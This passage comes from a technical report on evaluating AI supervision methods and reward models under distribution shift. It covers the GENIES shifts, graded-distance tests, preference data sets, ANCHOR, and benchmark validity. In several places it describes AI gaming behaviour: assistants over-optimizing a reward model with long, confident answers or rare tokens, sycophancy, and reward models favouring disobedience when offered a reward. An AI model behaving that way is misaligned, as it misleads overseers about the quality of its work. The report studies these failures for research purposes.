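Clymer and colleagues compared the results with a zero-shot baseline, in which the untuned model simply picks the response it finds more predictable as text. Across the shifts, the tuned model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the baseline's. The tuned model agreed with the baseline on 70% of test examples but with the gold labels on only 66%, so it did well mainly where the right answer was already the more natural-sounding one. The cause is unclear. If the model had learned predictability as a shortcut, the effect should have been strongest where the shortcut worked well on the training data, but that relation was weak (a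 correlation of 0.2). Success on a test is poor evidence for a supervision method if the untuned model already picks the right response, so a good set of tests needs some cases in which the untuned model picks the wrong one.

For their benchmark, Clymer and colleagues chose 15 shifts that were varied and on which standard fine-tuning did badly:

| Type | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | General instructions and examination questions | Answers in Spanish; pattern puzzles; ranking puzzles |
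| Extreme | Easy instructions; easy code; poor responses | Hard instructions; hard code; good responses |
| Extreme | Mathematics; pattern puzzles; history textbooks | Persuasive comments; US history; historical fiction |
| Probing | Pairs in which the better response is shorter | Pairs in which the better response is longer |
| Probing | General instructions and examination questions | Requests for wrong answers; common misconceptions; sycophancy; survival motives; offers of a reward |

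In the second and third rows, the items pair up in order. The gold labels vary in quality. A student who checked samples from seven of the data sets agreed with the labels almost every time on six of them. The seventh contains pairs of persuasive comments, where the label depends on which comment got more upvotes, and the student agreed with the label on only 14 of 23 pairs.

In the benchmark's best-known result, choosing between two methods by ID accuracy would have selected the one with the smaller OOD gain. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, reached an average ID accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.86 for mass mean shift. Mass mean shift averages the model's internal activations for good and for bad responses, takes the difference as a direction, and prefers whichever response lies further along it. On the 15 shifts, LoRA's average gain over the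 zero-shot baseline was 4% and mass mean shift's was 12%, measured as a share of what the model could achieve after tuning on the target task.

This shows that ID accuracy can be a bad guide, but it is weak evidence that mass mean shift generalizes better. LoRA is ahead on eight of the 15 shifts, and about two-thirds of mass mean shift's total lead comes from the shift from short to long responses. There, LoRA kept choosing the shorter response and gained nothing over a baseline that was almost always wrong. Mass mean shift gained 0.63, but random guessing would have gained 0.52. Clymer and colleagues had also picked the 15 shifts partly because LoRA did badly on them, which puts LoRA at a disadvantage in any comparison on those shifts. A fairer benchmark would choose the hard shifts using one set of models or training runs and compare methods on another.

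LLaMA-30B is far behind current models, so these results are best treated as historical. Within the LLaMA family, larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the probing ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that existing reward models still generalize poorly. It reports that their accuracy is highly sensitive to which language model wrote the responses, since different models' responses differ in length, structure and style. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tests newer models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families under paraphrase, translation and a move from general chat to mathematics and code. All of these shifts resemble the extreme ones, so they don't show whether a newer reward model would still favour disobedience when the prompt offers $100. Rerunning the probing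 tests on newer reward models would show this.

### Why one out-of-distribution test is too few

If robustness were a single quality, one good OOD test would be enough to measure it. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on at most 128 examples from one data set, and tested them on seven others. These are the accuracies of the largest model in each family after training on a data set called SNLI, averaged over three runs:

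| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI (OOD) | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (OOD) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS (OOD) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two are about equal on MNLI, but OPT appears much more robust if tested only on SciTail and much less robust if tested only on PAWS. OPT scored 86% on MNLI but no better than guessing on PAWS.

Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether progress on one OOD test goes with progress on another during training. A plain correlation would be misleading here, because most scores rise as a model learns the task. They therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the part of each OOD score that ID performance predicts. At each checkpoint $t$ of a training run, they record the ID score $s_t^{\text{ind}}$ and the score $s_t^{d}$ on each OOD test $d$. They fit a curve $f^d$ that predicts the OOD score from the ID score,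 and keep the residual, meaning the amount by which the model did better or worse than predicted:

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{ind}}), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

An invented run with four checkpoints shows the difference this makes:

| Checkpoint | ID score | Test A | Residual on A | Test B | Residual on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57 | +2 | 49 | −1 |
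| 2 | 70 | 58 | −2 | 56 | −1 |
| 3 | 80 | 63 | −2 | 69 | +5 |
| 4 | 90 | 72 | +2 | 68 | −3 |

Both OOD scores mostly rise with the ID score, and the raw correlation between the two OOD scores is 0.80. When a straight line is fitted to predict each OOD score from the ID score, the correlation between the residuals is −0.67. At the checkpoints where the model does better on test A than its ID score predicts, it does worse than predicted on test B.

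In the real runs, partial correlations were positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. Neither a larger model nor a different training set made the pattern more regular. Agreement between two tests on one model is therefore not a reason to drop one of them for the next model.

This evidence covers only one task, and the correlations compare checkpoints within a training run, whereas a tester usually wants to compare methods. Two tests could disagree about checkpoints and still rank supervision methods in the same order. But the table of accuracies doesn't depend on checkpoint comparisons carrying over to methods, and it contains large reversals. For a supervision method, it seems sensible to use several different kinds of shift, report each one separately, and say in advance which matter most for the claim.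 An average over tests can hide that a method gains ten points on one and loses eight on another.

### Tests graded by distance

Several unrelated OOD tests can show that a method fails somewhere, but not how far from its training data it still works. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this for programming problems in *The Generalization Spectrum*. They started from 64 training problems and built four tests for each, which share less and less with the original. The first test asks for the same program in C++ instead of Python. The second keeps the same computation but changes the story in the problem. The third is a different problem that needs the same family of algorithm, and the fourth is a recent problem with no deliberate connection to the original.

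The researchers trained a small reasoning model on the 64 problems in different ways, including imitation of worked solutions and reinforcement learning, which rewards programs that pass the tests. To compare these two methods, they picked checkpoints that solved about 60% of the original problems, so that neither would look better at transfer just because it had learned more of the training set. They also tried putting a matching solved problem in the prompt, without any training.

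| | Original | C++ | New story | Same algorithm family | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| Imitation | 61% | 41% | 31% | 19% | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60% | 54% | 38% | 33% | 35% |
| Solved problem in the prompt | 65% | 57% | 63% | 17% | 10% |

The best method depends on how far the test problems are from the original ones. Including a solved problem in the prompt works much better than the other methods when only the story changes, but much worse on unrelated problems, where it does worse than no help. A single OOD test at either distance would have given a clear but misleading answer. The model that learned by imitation lost nearly all of its gain when the story changed, so it had apparently learned to recognize the original text more than the underlying computation.

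The results for the most distant tests are less certain. When Zhang and colleagues used 256 training problems instead of 64, reinforcement learning kept its lead on the C++ versions and part of its lead on the new stories, but all methods performed about equally on the two most distant tests. The tests are also unevenly spaced. By a measure of textual similarity, problems from the same algorithm family were hardly closer to the originals than unrelated problems, and the unrelated problems had higher difficulty ratings. Comparing each score with the model's score before training, as the table allows, corrects for much of the difference in difficulty.

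A similar scale would suit the hospital example. The target data could be scans of other patients from machine B, then scans from the same model of machine in another hospital, then scans from a third manufacturer's machine. Researchers would compare the supervision method with plain training at checkpoints that perform equally well on the nearest scans, and see whether either one's performance drops sooner.

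Graded tests are more useful now that the ordinary held-out test has become less informative, at least for some models. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then gave both copies the test. Training on the test questions gave little or no advantage. On the MATH benchmark, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 74.04% after training on the training questions and 74.00% after training on the test questions. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare questions, the scores were 75.2% and 75.6%, up from 52.2% before training. With ordinary fine-tuning on solutions, the gap on MATH was still large (42.0% against 64.2%).

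Chen and colleagues attribute this to the test questions being too similar to the training questions. Another possible reason is that this kind of reinforcement learning only rewards correct final answers and never shows the model a solution, so it may teach little about any particular question. Either way, testing on new questions reveals little about how far the model's learning extends. Chen and colleagues report similarly small gaps on MedQA, so new questions from the same examination would be a weak test there too.

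A difference did appear at greater distances. Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 closely related questions, then measured the gain on five groups of questions increasingly distant in meaning from the training set. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the gain shrank from 7.25 points on the nearest group to 1.25 on the fourth, and on the farthest group the model scored 2.5 points lower than before training. Each group had only 80 questions, so that 2.5-point loss amounts to two questions. The steady decline is better evidence than the final loss, and a three-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

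### Exposure during pretraining

For large models, an OOD test should also differ from the pretraining data. A supposedly unfamiliar test may be familiar to the student because pretraining included the test items themselves, perhaps with their answers, or just many examples of the same kind.

For images, the second kind of exposure is now usual. Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with the noise, blur and other damage that ImageNet-C adds artificially. A model trained on such a collection has already been trained on most of the ImageNet-C corruptions, so a high score may reflect that training rather than an ability to handle something new. To replace ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues made LAION-C, which uses six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny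 unrelated pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips.

Li and colleagues' evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to models than ImageNet-C is reasonable but not conclusive. On a standard measure of the difference between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from the web images and ImageNet-C is about 40. Models also do much worse on LAION-C, but that is partly because Li and colleagues made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or a standard model could only guess, and difficult images are not necessarily unfamiliar. A mosaic of tiny pictures is also a strange thing to ask a model to classify. Good results on LAION-C would suggest that a method copes with novelty in general, but the test doesn't represent any particular use.

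How much prior exposure matters depends on which model the shift is meant to test. ImageNet-C is still hard for AlexNet, the supervisor in Jeon and colleagues' image experiments, so it can be used to test what happens when supervisors like AlexNet label unfamiliar images. It is a poor choice for testing whether a student trained on web data can handle images unlike any it has seen. Even in the first case, a student may beat its supervisor because it has already learned what blurred objects look like. That advantage may be realistic if future models will have learned from kinds of data that their human supervisors don't know, but the result would not support a claim about data that are new to both student and supervisor.

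Exposure to text is harder to check. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting whether their models had seen the test sets in pretraining. Most of the results were inconclusive, though they found no sign that the models had memorized the tests outright. OLMo2's pretraining data are public, but their volume made a direct search difficult.

A little exposure to the target task during tuning can spoil a test. When Clymer and colleagues replaced six of 650 training examples with examples from the target task, accuracy changed completely on many of their shifts, including the one that tests for sycophancy. On the shift from short to long responses, however, the model still favored short responses even when a tenth of its training examples came from the target task. Searching the tuning data for anything that resembles the target data is therefore worthwhile, and it is much easier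 than searching the pretraining data.

Test items written after the models' pretraining ended are the best protection against memorized answers, and Zhang and colleagues used recent programming problems for this reason. The models may still be familiar with the type of problem, and new items may differ from older ones in other ways, such as difficulty. If no new items are available, the experimenter can at least score the student on the target data before training it on any of the supervisor's labels, and choose another test if the student already does nearly as well as the gold-label reference model.

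## Choosing test tasks for preference labels and reward models

The correct preference label for a pair of replies can change from one data set to another, whereas blurring a photograph leaves its gold label correct. Suppose two collections of helpfulness preferences contain the same question about a headache and the same two replies. In one, a rater picks the friendlier reply. In the other, several annotators grade both replies and mark down the friendlier one for leaving out a warning. Each label is correct under the instructions for its own data set. A new preference data set can differ from the old one in its prompts, response style, annotators and rule for what counts as better, often all at once.

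The six data sets that Le and colleagues used show how large these differences can be. The first three concern helpfulness and the last three harmlessness. Lengths are average numbers of tokens, the word pieces that language models read.

| Data set | Basis of the labels | Prompt length | Length of preferred response | Pairs in which the preferred response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | People choose between two responses | 162 | 56 | 59% |
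| HelpSteer3 | Several people grade each pair | 565 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 scores several qualities | 182 | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | People choose between two responses | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Which response is safer | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Several responsible-AI criteria | 137 | 47 | 34% |

The last column shows that changing the data set does not always expose a shortcut. In all three harmlessness sets, the preferred response is usually the shorter one, perhaps because refusals are short. A reward model that had learned only to prefer shorter responses, and nothing about harm, could get up to 57% of pairs right on Anthropic Harmless and up to 66% on RAIL, so it would seem to transfer well.

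Different users can also want different answers to the same question. Most benchmarks don't test this because they assume one universal preference. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on ranking responses to suit a range of preferences, and the best model picked the right response from several only 49.27% of the time.

### Training on one preference data set and testing on others

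The protocol of Le and colleagues addresses the claim of unfamiliar testing. It has three steps:

1. Choose one data set, such as HelpSteer3. Drop the tied pairs, set some aside for validation and split the remaining training pairs into two halves.
2. Run the usual weak-to-strong experiment on this data set alone. The supervisor learns from the first half and labels the second with probabilities that the first response is better, and the student learns from these.
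3. Test the supervisor, the student and the gold-label reference model on held-out pairs from that data set and on the other two data sets in the same category. No examples from those two may go into training, labelling or tuning.

Le and colleagues did this with each of the six data sets as the source, using three seeds and two pairs of models. Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B in one pair, and Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B in the other. Each method therefore has 12 ID results and 24 OOD results. They kept helpfulness and harmlessness separate, so the labels have the same broad aim in training and testing, unlike in Jeon and colleagues' preference experiment.

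They compared plain weak-to-strong training, the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, and SEAM, in which the large model writes rationales to help the small one choose its labels. Their own method, ANCHOR (Representation Anchoring), is based on the idea that training on one data set's weak labels may replace a pretrained model's broadly useful features with ones that suit only that data set.

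ANCHOR keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalizes the student for drifting away from it. At the last layer, the student represents each token $t$ of a response $y$ as a vector $h_t$ of $d$ numbers, and the frozen copy represents the same token as $h_t^{\text{ref}}$. The drift on that response is the average squared difference:

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{d\,|y|}\sum_{t \in y}\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

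Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. If $q$ is the supervisor's probability that response $y^a$ is better than $y^b$, and $p$ is the student's, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)}_{\text{match the supervisor}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\left[D(x,y^a)+D(x,y^b)\right]}_{\text{stay near the pretrained model}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is plain weak-to-strong training. A very large $\lambda$ would stop the student from learning the task. Le and colleagues chose $10^{-4}$, which is a light penalty. If every number in every vector moved by 10, the second term would add 0.02 to the loss, while the first term is 0.69 for a student that guesses. Their choice was the smallest of the three values they tried and worked best, so an even smaller one might work better.

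ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. This count overstates its strength under shift, because it includes ID gains and a score that subtracts any ID loss from the OOD gain. By accuracy alone, with ties shared, ANCHOR came first in 9.5 of the 12 ID cases but only 11 of the 24 OOD cases. SEAM came first in seven of the OOD cases, plain training in four and the confidence loss in two. On average, ANCHOR's accuracy was 1.1 points above plain training's on ID data and 0.9 points above it on OOD data, so its students were slightly better in general but lost about as much accuracy under the shift as plainly trained students did.

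ANCHOR's effect differed greatly between data sets, which the averages don't show. When the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. When the student trained on Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR lowered its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 68.9% to 66.3%.

The Qwen student that fell 2.61 points behind its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful was an ANCHOR student. Other models' scores on the same two test sets help to explain the failure:

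| Qwen model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, trained on HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Student, plain training | 72.7% | 59.4% |
| Student, ANCHOR | 76.1% | 56.8% |
| Student, SEAM | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Reference model, gold labels from HelpSteer3 | 79.2% | 58.4% |
| Reference model, gold labels from Anthropic Helpful | 65.4% | 71.3% |

Even when trained on gold labels from HelpSteer3, the large model did worse on Anthropic Helpful than the small supervisor, so mistakes in the supervisor's labels can't be the main problem. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to didn't help either. SEAM's student did much better on Anthropic Helpful, but it scored more than 11 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3.

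We do not know exactly what fails to transfer. HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long as Anthropic Helpful's, its preferred responses are about seven times as long, and the two datasets have different annotators and labelling procedures. Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and say their experiments do not separate its causes.

Separating them requires tests in which only one thing changes. An experimenter could have new annotators label the same pairs, or keep the annotators and prompts and collect responses from another language model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) partly does this by comparing reward models trained on different preference data sets, testing them all on UltraFeedback pairs that a single reward model had relabelled. Models trained on Anthropic's data and on PKU-SafeRLHF gave good and bad responses clearly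 different scores, yet did worse than a model trained on the SHP data set. The paper attributes this to their training data having less connection to the comparisons in the test. However, because one reward model supplied the test labels, the test measures agreement with that model, which may have faults of its own.

### When the out-of-distribution test is easier

In the same experiments, a Llama student with plain training on Anthropic Harmless scored 73.1% on held-out pairs from that data set and 92.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which was OOD for it. Perhaps PKU-SafeRLHF is simply easier. But there is a more serious problem with using it as a test of robustness, which appears when the test set stays the same and only the training data change. These are the scores of gold-label reference models on PKU-SafeRLHF:

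| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (ID) | 89.3% | 88.1% |
| Anthropic Harmless (OOD) | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| RAIL (OOD) | 96.5% | 95.3% |

Training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself gave the worst results, even though RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs. Cleaner labels in the other two data sets might be the reason. Because these shifts did no harm, a good score on PKU-SafeRLHF after training on either of the other two is not evidence that a supervision method can withstand a harmful shift.

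*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on videos that people had marked as passing or failing. The in-distribution test used held-out videos from this set, and the out-of-distribution test used videos from other generators, including Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0.

| What the reward model judges | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible physics and undeformed subjects | 78.48% | 80.08% |
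| Match between video and prompt | 79.02% | 60.25% |

On physics and deformity, OOD accuracy was higher than ID accuracy. Four of the seven rival reward models also did better on the OOD videos, one of them by 17 points. Both sets were unfamiliar to the rivals, which had trained on other data, so their better scores suggest that the OOD pairs were no harder. Both tests were correctly labeled OOD, but accuracy dropped only on the match between video and prompt, where it fell by almost 19 points with the change of generators.

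### What to measure

Four measurements are common, and each can miss failures that another would catch.

| Measurement | Procedure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Count the test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score | Excessive scores for responses unlike those in the test |
| Best-of-n selection | Let the reward model pick one of n responses, then check the pick against gold labels | Errors on responses that the assistant rarely writes |
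| Win rate under a model judge | Have a language model compare two assistants' answers to the same prompts | Mistakes that the judge shares with the reward model |
| Behaviour after training | Train an assistant to earn high scores, then test the assistant | Failures that appear only with another assistant or longer training |

Pairwise accuracy and best-of-four selection can rank reward models differently. Le and colleagues had Llama students pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With plain training, the student trained on HelpSteer3 had lower pairwise accuracy than the one trained on Anthropic Helpful (69.6% against 70.3%) but picked the best response slightly more often (45.2% against 44.2%). ANCHOR beat plain training on both measures for all three helpfulness sources.

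Best-of-n selection is a mild test, because the assistant itself doesn't change. A usual measure of how far a method moves an assistant is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new response distribution $\pi$ and the original one $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence from the original assistant is zero if nothing has changed. Picking the best of $n$ responses gives a divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.6 for four responses and 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so the trained assistant can often write responses that the original would almost never have written and for which nobody collected preferences.

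The classic study of this problem is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes their set-up, a fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human annotators, which let them track the true reward while they optimized against an imperfect copy. The true reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. This is over-optimization: the assistant's measured score keeps improving while its responses get worse. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

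$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The true reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it rises to 1.36 at a divergence of about 7, falls to 0.98 at 25 and returns to zero at about 55. A test that stopped at 7 would miss the problem entirely.

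*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train an assistant directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The true reward was a win rate judged by GPT-4. In teaching material on RLHF, Lambert describes this recurring pattern, in which downstream evaluations peak and then decline while the training reward climbs. Assistants may learn to give long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or to repeat rare tokens that score well.

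It is therefore best to save several checkpoints during training and plot gold-label performance against KL divergence for each supervision method. If assistants trained against a method's students can train only a little longer before they get worse, a comparison at a single checkpoint could make the method look either useless or far superior.

The trained assistant also needs testing on unfamiliar prompts, since it may behave badly on them even if the reward model is accurate there. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this problem, considered both generalization and the variety of an assistant's outputs. Both are worth measuring, because an assistant might earn high scores everywhere by giving much the same kind of answer to every prompt.

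### How well benchmarks predict results after training

Training an assistant for every reward model is expensive, so most researchers rely on benchmarks. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), has prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each paired with a chosen and a rejected response. It was meant to include out-of-distribution queries. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

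*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

RewardBench 2 also tests whether its scores predict results in best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n selection, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. For reinforcement learning, 17 different reward models were each used to train the same assistant. The assistant averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a version trained directly on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward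 models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the assistant's average to about 60.3 too, so a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark hardly affected the result.

Compatibility between reward model and assistant mattered more. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the assistant because they were built on a different base model. Training the reward model and the assistant on different prompts also hurt. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. In a test of a supervision method, the method's student and the plainly trained student should therefore start from the same base model, preferably the assistant's own, and learn from the same prompts. Otherwise, a difference between their results may reflect compatibility with the assistant rather than the effect of the supervision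 method.

Later evidence is less favourable to benchmarks. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same assistant, the training reward rose steadily in both runs, but the assistant's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

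Lai and colleagues think that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For example, if a user says that a presentation went terribly, a reward model might correctly prefer the more sympathetic reply, but do so because it has bullet points. An assistant trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's rationale did not match a reference rationale in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with the trained assistants' performance (0.22 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 when verdicts counted as correct only if their rationales also matched.

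Those last figures are probably too good to be typical. They come from a handful of reward models, most of them closely related, and one collapsed assistant can strongly affect such a correlation. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference rationales and decided whether the others matched. But the divergence between two equally accurate reward models doesn't depend on that.

Lian and colleagues found something similar in video. They trained one reward model on ordinary pairs of passing and failing videos, and another that also learned to give similar scores to any two passing videos. The reward models' pairwise accuracies were 77.6% and 78.3%. When each was used to train the same video generator, the generator's motion-quality score rose from −0.10 to 0.17 with the first and 0.33 with the second. Their explanation is that the first reward model gave a few acceptable videos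 extremely high scores, and training then pushed the generator toward such scores. Pairwise accuracy can't detect this because it depends only on which video scores higher, not on the size of the difference.

The high correlation in *RewardBench 2* and the low ones in *R-Align* are compatible. *RewardBench 2* used a mild task to compare 113 reward models with a wide range of scores. *R-Align* used reinforcement learning to compare reward models that all scored between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. So a benchmark can identify bad reward models but is much less useful for choosing among good ones, which is usually what a comparison of supervision methods requires. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) adds a little evidence on preferences that differ between users. The best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning.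 The reported correlations are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that only six reward models were ranked, too few to establish much.

### Model judges

Many of these tests use a language model to judge which response is better, and the judge's accuracy depends on its instructions. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B as a judge on RewardBench 2 with different instructions. It scored 57.0% with a plain prompt, 50.6% when it first wrote its own criteria for each question, and 70.5% with a guide that a stronger model had developed from 100 labelled cases in each domain. Some of the gain from the guide may come from learning rules particular to this benchmark. Anyone who reports a win rate should therefore fix the judge's prompt before seeing any results and report it in full.

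Judges can also fail under distribution shift. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a judge on mathematics raised its accuracy on mathematical pairs from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. A judge that is reliable on the tuning data still needs checking on the target data.

A judge's systematic errors are more dangerous than its random ones. If a judge errs at random with probability $e$, a true win rate $w$ appears as $w(1-e) + (1-w)e$. A true rate of 60% looks like 56% when $e$ is 20%, so random errors shrink the apparent difference but don't reverse it. A judge that systematically overrates long answers, however, will favour whichever method taught its student to overrate them too. To check for this, the experimenter can have people label a random sample of the judged pairs, then compare the judge's error rate when the longer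 response is better with its error rate when the shorter one is.

### Choosing test pairs by disagreement

Most reward models agree on most pairs, so much of the effort of labelling a test set goes into pairs that can't distinguish between them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead look for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. They first rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models $A$ and $B$, they then pick the prompts and responses with the largest value of

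$$\left|\,[s_A(y_1)-s_A(y_2)]-[s_B(y_1)-s_B(y_2)]\,\right|.$$

If reward model $A$ scores the first response 0.7 higher than the second, and $B$ scores the second 0.4 higher than the first, their disagreement is 1.1. Luo and colleagues took 1,000 rewritten prompts from six benchmarks, collected five responses to each and scored them with ten reward models. They used the ten largest disagreements for each of the 45 pairs of reward models as test cases, 450 in total, and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which response was better. They then ranked the reward models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the wins and losses.

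The ranking was very different from RewardBench 2's. The table shows the seven reward models whose scores appear in Malik and colleagues' list of top models.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6% |
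| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 26.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1% |

The best model on RewardBench 2 came last of all ten. For these seven, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.32. Luo and colleagues take these results as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate some models' robustness.

The percentages are easy to misread. When two reward models prefer different responses, one agrees with the judge and the other doesn't, so the average over all ten models is about 50% however good they are. A figure of 24.9% means that the judge usually disagreed with a model in its most extreme disagreements with the other nine, not that the model is wrong about three-quarters of ordinary pairs. The choice of pairs also depends on how each model's scores are spread. When a model's scores are rescaled, a single extreme score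 compresses all the others, which changes which pairs count as large disagreements.

Different preferences about answer style could also explain part of the result. In one published case, about a lemming jumping off a cliff, a Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and the judge preferred the more comprehensive one. The judge's preferences are probably not only its own, since it agreed with the majority vote of three researchers on 94.5% of 200 disputed pairs. The ranking was also stable over five runs with new prompts and responses.

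For comparing two supervision methods, a random sample of disagreements is more useful than the most extreme ones, because it gives an estimate of the difference in accuracy. If two students disagree on a share $\delta$ of the target pairs, and student $A$ is right in a share $p$ of those disagreements, then

$$\text{accuracy}_A - \text{accuracy}_B = \delta\,(2p-1).$$

Suppose the students disagree on 600 of 5,000 unlabelled pairs, so $\delta$ is 12%. People label a random 200 of the 600, and $A$ is right on 130 of them. The estimated difference is 0.12 × 0.30, or 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. If people had labelled 200 pairs drawn at random from all 5,000, the standard error would have been about 2.4 points, and they could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

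## Testing supervision that was given only on easier tasks

Labelling a few hundred disputed pairs works only if people can tell which response is better. When they can't, a developer may have to rely on the easy-to-hard claim that labels on easier tasks are enough to supervise harder ones.

To test that claim, an experimenter needs a domain with gold labels at every level of difficulty. The experimenter trains the model on only the easy labels and uses the hard labels only to score it, so the hard tasks stand in for work that people cannot check. GENIES uses the same design in its shifts from easy to hard instructions and code.

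Somebody has already solved the hard tasks in such a test. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more generally that results on an easier substitute are informative only about the evaluation setting. A partial remedy is to use questions that people often get wrong but whose correct answers are known. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task with gold labels on which human annotators were only 60% accurate.

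### Defining difficulty

Four definitions are common:

| Definition | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| School grade | A curriculum label for each question | Coarse, and models may struggle with a question for young children |
| Number of steps | Worked solutions, or problems generated to a set length | Ignores how hard each step is |
| Human success rate | Answers from several people to every question | Expensive, and imprecise with few people |
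| Model success rate | Many answers from one model, or answers from many models | Depends on the models, and wrong gold labels look like hard questions |

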